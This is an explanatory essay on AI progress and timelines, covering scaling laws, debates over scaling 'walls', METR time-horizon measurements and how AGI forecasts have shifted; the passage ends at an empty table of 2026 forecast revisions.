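# Does the pace of AI progress matter if very powerful AI is coming anyway?

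## What does it mean to call the pace of AI progress a distraction?

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it will improve and about when, if ever, it will outdo human experts at most intellectual work. Some expect the methods behind recent progress to stop producing gains. Others expect machines more capable than any person, but disagree about whether they will arrive in 2027 or 2045. A common reply to both groups is that the argument is a distraction because very powerful AI is coming anyway. On this view, it makes little difference whether it takes five years or twenty, since most people now alive will live to see it and the useful preparations are the same either way.

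In November 2026, many people changed their forecasts of when very powerful AI would arrive. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had just estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered the new forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Two days later, the economics writer Noah Smith doubted that a sudden burst of AI improving itself was the right thing to argue about, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

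### Scaling, AGI and superintelligence

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs containing billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network predicts well. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the network learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Scaling means improving the system by using a larger network, more data and more computing power.

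Foundation Capital's *Has AI scaling hit a limit?*, an investor's essay from November 2024, traces the idea to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued in 2019 that over the field's 70 years, methods that leaned on raw computing power had kept beating clever attempts to write human knowledge into programs. A year later researchers at OpenAI, the company that went on to make ChatGPT, put numbers on the idea. They found that models improved along a smooth curve as size, data and computing power grew together. A formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law, and in its simplest form it reads

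$$L \approx a\,C^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ is the computing power spent on training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to past training runs. If $b$ were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the error by about 11 per cent, and the fifth tenfold increase would cut it by the same proportion as the first. So progress along the curve is predictable, but it gets expensive. The formula also covers prediction error and nothing else. How much a given fall in error adds to a model's ability to write software or prove theorems is a further question. By late 2024, reports of disappointing new models had led some people in the field to say that scaling was near its limit.

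The terms for what scaling might lead to are less precise than the formula. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no pithy definition. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, cite both and conclude that the definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people who offer them. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Very powerful AI falls between the two and is at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. The "distraction" reply assumes that very powerful AI is coming.

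The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that vague terms like these can still be useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers looking up from below can sensibly rope themselves together for the cloud and pack cameras for the view above, even though they won't be able to say exactly which step took them into the cloud. Ord adds that the terms become much less useful as AGI gets close, and that people can already debate whether current models count as AGI.

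### Why a timeline is a distribution and not a year

In this field, a "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over when a named milestone will be reached. The person assigns some probability to next year, some to the year after, and so on, which can continue for decades. People usually quote one number from the distribution, such as the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. An 80% interval runs from the date by which they think there is a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which they think there is a 90% chance.

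These can lie far apart. Ord takes as his example a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, held earlier in 2026. It concerned AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also sorts the same forecast by US presidential term:

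| When very powerful AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| During the current term | 28% |
| During the next term | 35% |
| During the term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A policymaker who heard "2030" would probably take it to mean 2029 to 2031, and would plan for only one row of that table. Ord thinks a fairer summary is that Kokotajlo has almost no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away.

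Newspapers have confused a forecast's most likely year, or mode, with its median. *AI 2027* was named for the year its forecasters considered most likely, and their medians were later. When the group behind it, the AI Futures Project, published a new model, the *Washington Post* compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, which exaggerated how far his view had moved. The forecasters objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

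The shape of the distribution also explains some disagreements that look deeper than they are. Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. On that distribution, the world could well be transformed within a few years, but ten to twenty years is more likely. People worried about catastrophe tend to make the first point because the stakes are so high, more cautious commentators tend to make the second, and each side can think the other is denying its point.

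### Destination, date and speed

"Pace" can mean when AI reaches some level of ability, or how fast its abilities and their effects change along the way. Both are distinct from the destination, meaning what AI will eventually be able to do.

The date when very powerful AI arrives doesn't determine how fast AI improves before then. Suppose it arrives in 2035. Abilities might climb steadily for nine years while schools, courts and employers adjust, or they might barely move until 2034 and then leap. People would have much more warning in the first case. How quickly AI affects society also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and households. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They think it may transform society, but they reject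 the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

In an early and influential essay, *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2024) treated the destination, the date and the speed of AI progress very differently. He wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" and that it might take longer, "but I’m confident we’ll get there". He was much vaguer about the date, since two thousand days from the essay's publication in September 2024 end in March 2030, and five thousand end in the middle of 2038. He was reassuring about speed, expecting the great achievements to come incrementally and most jobs to change more slowly than people think.

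Altman was confident because deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "got predictably better with scale", and people kept putting more resources into it. He thought details remained to be worked out, but that "it's a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge". This comes close to calling the pace of progress a distraction, though Altman was dismissing technical obstacles, not arguments about dates. The press still took up the date, the vaguest part of his forecast. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away* (Morris, 2024), published in *Fortune* the next day, led with it.

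Two years later, the philosopher Dan Williams made a similar distinction for a different purpose in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this feedback, known as recursive self-improvement, will dramatically speed up progress. The second is that the process will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at almost every cognitive task. The third is that those systems will remake the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

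Williams separates two parts of each claim: its direction, meaning where AI is going, and its speed and scale. His own sympathies are with the sceptics, or at least with those who admit how quickly AI has been improving. He argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and this one predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history. But he thinks even the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual. They dispute the speed and scale but not the direction, and he regards that concession as hugely important. He also says that none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, so the people he affectionately calls crazy might be right about speed and scale too.

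Agreeing with Williams about AI's "direction" does not commit a sceptic to a particular destination. A sceptic can agree that AI is heading towards doing more and more of what people do and still doubt that it will match top experts at nearly everything, which in Williams's terms is a doubt about scale.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that pace is a distraction rests on more than one belief. Written out in full, the argument runs:

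1. Progress will not stop short of very powerful AI.
2. Nobody will prevent it.
3. The date cannot be forecast well enough to be useful.
4. The best actions are the same across all plausible dates.

Therefore attention should move from the date to preparation.

Premises 1 and 2 together mean that very powerful AI is coming "anyway". If the technology might stall, some of the preparation might be wasted. If people could block it, preparing for its arrival would have to compete with trying to stop it.

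Premises 3 and 4 are about the date, and a little decision theory shows how they differ. Let $U(a,t)$ stand for how well things turn out if people take action $a$ and very powerful AI arrives at date $t$. Someone who learned the date in advance could choose the best action for it, and so could expect $E[\max_a U(a,t)]$, where $E$ is the average over all the possible dates, weighted by their probability. Someone who had to choose without knowing could expect at best $\max_a E[U(a,t)]$. What it would be worth to know the date is the gap between them:

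$$E[\max_a U(a,t)] - \max_a E[U(a,t)]$$

Under premise 4, a single action is best at every date that might occur, so the gap is zero. Under premise 3, the gap can be any size, but forecasting cannot close much of it.

Either premise would make research into dates a poor use of effort, but they lead to different plans. If premise 4 holds, planners can ignore the date. If only premise 3 holds, early and late arrival still require different actions, and planners have to divide their effort to prepare for both without knowing which they will face.

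Some people accept some of the premises and reject others. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, accepts premise 4 in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), where she tells readers to choose actions that suit any timeline. But the action she wants is an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models, which only makes sense if premise 2 is false. Premise 2 also has a different kind of critic. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote, along with the idea that only they can keep the public safe from what they build. Hanna and Bender also see the air of inevitability around AGI as part of a sales pitch.

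In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Cal Newport disagrees with premise 1 of the argument, at least for today's leading firms. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, but, as his title indicates, he still sees a danger in the attempt.

The AI Futures Project rejects premise 3, since its work is publishing forecasts. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Because they assume this, they take no position on premise 2. Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), is much closer to premise 3. He would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within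 three to five years, or if they showed only ordinary improvement after five years. Ord agrees that nobody can predict the date precisely, but he rejects premise 4 because some projects, such as founding a research field, are worthwhile only if there are years to spare.

None of the four premises is about speed. A person could accept them all, stop reading forecasts, and still care a great deal whether the change, once under way, takes two years or twenty. Altman's own position has moved in that direction. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he was backing calls to slow AI down, as were Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

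## Did scaling hit a wall?

Premise 1 is that progress will not stop before AI becomes very powerful. Between 2022 and 2025, several prominent people said that progress was already stopping, or that the method behind it could not produce much more. They talked about AI hitting a "wall", but they meant different things.

### One formula, two readings

Both sides could appeal to the same research. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how well language models of many sizes predicted text they had not been trained on. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50% chance, and 0.11 if it gave it a 90%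 chance. The prediction error in a scaling law is the average loss over a large body of text.

When computing power was the limiting factor, the exponent $b$ in the scaling law $L \approx a\,C^{-b}$, which relates loss $L$ to computing power $C$, was about 0.050. At that rate, cutting the loss by 11% takes ten times as much computing power, and halving it takes $2^{20}$ times as much, or about a million times. If a training run cost $100 million and computing prices stayed the same, a run with an 11% lower loss would cost $1 billion, and one with a loss 11% lower still would cost $10 billion.

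An optimist can point out that the curve held while computing power grew a hundred-million-fold, and that Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the top end. A sceptic can reply that each step costs ten times as much as the last, and that the same researchers expected the curve to flatten before the loss reached zero. They can both be right and may still disagree about whether a training run was worth the money, because the formula predicts loss rather than the abilities people pay for.

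### Four kinds of wall

Someone who says that AI has hit a wall could mean any of these:

1. A method wall: one way of training, usually pre-training, stops producing useful gains.
2. A data wall: developers run out of good new text to train on.
3. A money wall: the next step up costs more money or electricity than anyone will provide.
4. An ability wall: AI systems stop getting better at tasks, whatever their developers try.

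Only an ability wall would contradict premise 1 directly. Developers who hit one of the others might still find a way round it.

The 2020 paper gives the data wall an exact form. If $N$ is the size of the network and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on, then

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where the other symbols are fitted constants. Suppose developers keep enlarging the network but find no new text. The term with $N$ in it shrinks towards zero, and the loss settles at $(D_c/D)^{\alpha_D}$. No larger network will take it lower. Kaplan and colleagues put $\alpha_D$ at about 0.095, so doubling the data lowers that floor by only about 6%.

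### From Marcus's essay to GPT-5

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the field, published an essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) reprints its central passage. In it, Marcus argued that predicting words was a long way from "genuine comprehension", which suggests an ability wall, and that scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever", which suggests a method wall. He didn't say when AI would hit either one. Several leaders of the field mocked him, including Altman, who wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic."

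Doubts about scaling grew in November 2024, when the news site The Information reported on Orion, the model OpenAI was then developing. Some OpenAI employees said it improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and one said it might be no better at coding. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of high-quality data. OpenAI had tried to fill the gap with text written by AI, which made the new model resemble the old ones. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic.

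In the same month, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who collected these reports in The Obsolete Newsletter, pointed out that Sutskever's new company would benefit if people believed this, because it had much less money than its rivals.

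Sutskever was describing the limits of a method, and he added that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever". The investor Marc Andreessen claimed more broadly that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, was describing a financial limit when he asked whether anyone would really train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Lovely concluded that only the returns to pre-training were levelling off. He expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly than before.

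He was wrong about the slower pace. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Talk of a wall peaked about seven months later, though nobody could have been sure of the acceleration from so few months of data.

Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl responded to the debate in an essay in December 2024. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) summarised the essay and quoted from it at length. The three writers advised readers to give less weight to industry insiders, who have a commercial interest in shaping what they say and "a track record of doing so". They thought the debate was irrelevant because companies had barely begun to use the abilities that models already had. A model that fails at a task one time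 in five, for example, still needs a person to watch it. They did not claim that models' abilities had hit a wall. They predicted that the newest technique, letting models compute for longer before answering, would help with coding and mathematics but much less with tasks such as translation.

In February 2025, Marcus again took up the subject, saying that pure scaling had failed. His main evidence was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, which had used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 and still made basic mistakes. But with the 2020 exponent, 15 times the computing power should cut the loss by only about 13%, so a modest improvement is consistent with the scaling law holding exactly. Such an improvement does count against people who had promised that the law would quickly lead to AGI, several of whom Marcus quoted.

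GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but many people who tried it saw no leap. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, but it had not happened. Companies had trained several models much larger than GPT-4 without any very large jump. Even so, he estimated that AI was improving at software work about 50% faster than its historical rate.

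The disappointment didn't last long among programmers. In January 2026 Willison wrote that two models released in late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now solve many harder coding problems.

### What took over from pre-training

The gains that followed came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A developer gives the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as writing code that must pass certain tests. The model tries the problem many times, and a program grades each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to passing answers more likely. After many thousands of problems, models learn habits such as checking their work and abandoning approaches that aren't working.

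Models trained this way also improve with more computing when they answer, because they can write out a long chain of reasoning first. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent example. Brown had found the same effect in poker, where letting a program compute for 20 seconds on a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But this extra computing has diminishing returns too. Lovely noticed that OpenAI's chart of o1's results had a logarithmic scale for computing and a linear one for scores, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the amount of computing.

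OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how much this stage of training can add. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, although they had roughly the same pre-training loss. Someone who looked only at pre-training would have missed this improvement.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov estimated how much models improve without better pre-training, using open-weight models, whose trained networks are published for anyone to use. Among models with equally good pre-training, scores on Epoch's index rose about 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, roughly half of recent progress has come from outside pre-training.

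Both techniques depend on being able to check the model's work. When attempts can be checked easily and correctly, the model can learn from a million of them. It gets less feedback, and some of it is wrong, if a busy expert has to make a debatable judgment about each attempt. Some results also take years to arrive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Marcus made a similar point in 2025, when he noticed that everyone using the new techniques was demonstrating them on mathematics and code. He thought they were unlikely to work well on open-ended real-world problems.

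### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

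$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. The AI usually finishes them several times faster, so the horizon isn't how long it can work alone. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of about that length, and the AI's chances on any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

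| Model | When METR published its estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks twice during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with more tasks. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) covered only models from 2024 onwards and found a doubling time of about three and a half months,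 or a tenfold increase each year.

Its author's best guess was that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had raised their spending on reinforcement learning from a very low base and could not keep multiplying it. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time in that update as roughly 3.6 months.

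The individual estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range that separated the best models of 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks.

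Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of the test. METR (2026) found in March that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is much more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

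A doubling of the time horizon is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it appears on the chart.

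The most serious weakness is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, wrote for METR (2026) that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. Kwa also noted that if a program can grade a task, companies can use it for reinforcement learning. The measure therefore consists of the kind of work that current training improves fastest. In another study in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers reviewed AI-written code fixes that had passed automatic tests and would have rejected about half.

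Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons of this kind with data from OpenAI and Google about their own research work. He estimated that the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. The companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch's index rather than measured by METR, and some of the tasks staff give AI may be impossible. But those problems would have to be enormous to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between tidy tasks and real ones.

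### Where each wall stood in December 2026

Pre-training did slow down, at least at OpenAI, and then it recovered. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pre-training losses on a fixed sample of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. A model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 raises that to about 47%. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

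A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the people who reported disappointing models in 2024 were describing real events, but Sutskever took one company's difficulties for a limit of the method. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks that pre-training had only become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. Anthropic's losses have kept falling too, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, showed in December. (He is the Jared Kaplan of the 2020 paper, and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

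The new figures don't show whether the 2020 formula still holds, because they plot loss against the date, while a scaling law relates loss to computing power. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against computing power, which would show how much of the recent fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. The faster fall in loss has also had a smaller effect on ability than one might expect. The Swedish site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR's researchers are still trying to explain why two broad indexes of capability show no matching break in trend.

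The data wall is the hardest to judge from outside, because companies rarely reveal what they train on. OpenAI's employees described a shortage in 2024, but it evidently did not stop the loss from falling in 2026. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage where answers can be checked, because the model produces its own training material. It helps much less in fields where people have written little and answers can't be checked automatically.

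Scaling has yet to reach its financial limit. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that training computing power has historically grown three to four times a year. At that rate it increases tenfold about every two years, which cuts loss by 11% on the 2020 exponent. The paper projects that this growth will become unaffordable soon after 2030, when the next steps would cost trillions of dollars. Investors were still paying in November 2026, when Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record, according to the Associated Press. But each further 11% cut costs ten times as much as the last, so the money must eventually run out unless better methods keep lowering the price.

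The mathematical results of late 2026 show that AI was nowhere near Andreessen's ceiling on capabilities, at least for work that can be checked. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in theoretical computer science, and supplied a proof that a computer could check line by line. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed, also with the help of AI.

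AI is much weaker at work that needs judgement. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

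These failures show AI's current limits, but an ability wall would mean that AI had stopped improving. AI was still improving quickly at the messy work inside OpenAI. The company estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

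## How well have forecasts of the arrival date held up?

Premise 3 is that nobody can forecast the date of very powerful AI well enough to be useful. Most of these forecasts cannot be graded yet because their dates are still in the future, but we can check how often forecasters have moved their dates and how well they predicted smaller steps along the way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviewed the main forecasting methods. (Language models drafted most of the text, and people checked it.) The report found that forecasts from surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power had all moved earlier over about five years, in some cases by decades.

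### Surveys and prediction platforms

The simplest way to forecast the date is to ask experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked them when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Katja Grace and colleagues have since run larger surveys of published AI researchers, asking when machines will outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for a 50% chance was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but the later one also drew on six publication venues instead of two, so some of the 13-year change may reflect who answered.

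The answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 the researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than their median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Such machines could presumably do every job, so it is hard to take both answers seriously. The results also depend on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement.

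Building AI does not make someone good at predicting it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

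Prediction platforms collect forecasts from anyone who wants to make one, and reward accuracy with points or money. On Metaculus, one of the best known, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A platform has to settle its questions eventually, so it has to define AGI as a list of tests that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues point out that a narrower target is easier to reach, which probably makes these dates earlier than survey dates. Forecasters also have little to gain from betting on a question that may not be settled for decades.

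### Computing power and benchmarks

Other forecasters start from the human brain. They estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and then work out when developers will have that much. Better algorithms make each unit of computing power go further, so forecasters multiply the two together and call the result effective compute. If the requirement is $G$ powers of ten above today's largest training run, and effective compute grows by $g$ powers of ten a year, then the wait in years is

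$$T = \frac{G}{g}$$

Suppose that $G$ is 12. The wait is 30 years if $g$ is 0.4, and only 15 years if $g$ is 0.8.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report used this approach and gave a median of about 2050. Computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than the report assumed. According to Sarma and colleagues, analysts who put the newer trends into similar models get a date of around 2030. The usual explanation is that the report underestimated algorithmic progress, but Cotra made about five separate changes when she revised her forecast in 2022, so that may not have been the only error.

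A deeper weakness is that $G$ is largely guesswork. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several powers of ten, and nobody has shown that matching it would be enough. Hans Moravec, who helped pioneer the method, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning in about 2000, and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project recounts this history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and thinks the method has done surprisingly well, given how early the forecasts were.

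Today's AI is good enough to measure directly, so many forecasters now extend the trend in a benchmark, such as METR's time horizon. They still have to decide what score would count as success. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought METR's trend was the best single piece of evidence, but he wondered whether automating coding would require a horizon of one month or 100 years. The horizon also varies with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times.

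### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project combines several of these methods and explains its revisions in detail, so outsiders can follow its record unusually well. They can also misread it easily, because the project forecasts several different milestones:

- A superhuman coder was the main milestone in 2025. It can do the work of an AI company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, with each of them working 30 times as fast and copied 30 times.
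- An Automated Coder is somewhat weaker, and became the main coding milestone in December 2025. It can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
- A top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the best people in nearly every field, which makes it very powerful AI. The project's forecasts also call it AGI.

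The project's December 2025 model has three stages. The first extends METR's trend to the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The trend may slow if developers run short of chips, money or electricity, and may accelerate if AI speeds up AI research or if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

The second stage runs from an Automated Coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It depends mainly on what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less during this stage, because experiments also need computing power, which is scarce.

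In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Progress speeds up if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and otherwise it may fizzle out. With the median settings, and research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling would take less time than the one before.

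The forecasters run the model many times with different values for each uncertain number, which produces a distribution of dates. Some of the values come from data, and the rest are guesses. Each forecaster then adjusts the result using their own judgement.

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

When the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the project's model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, distrusted the model and used 2030 instead. In December 2025, a new model put the same milestone as much as five years later, in December 2031.

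New evidence accounted for little of that delay. About one year came from new estimates, mostly of how fast time horizons were growing. Another two years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers. The old model had a bug in this calculation and didn't account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. The last two years came from expecting computing power and staff to grow more slowly, and from counting the computing power that experiments use.

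During 2026 the dates moved forward again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
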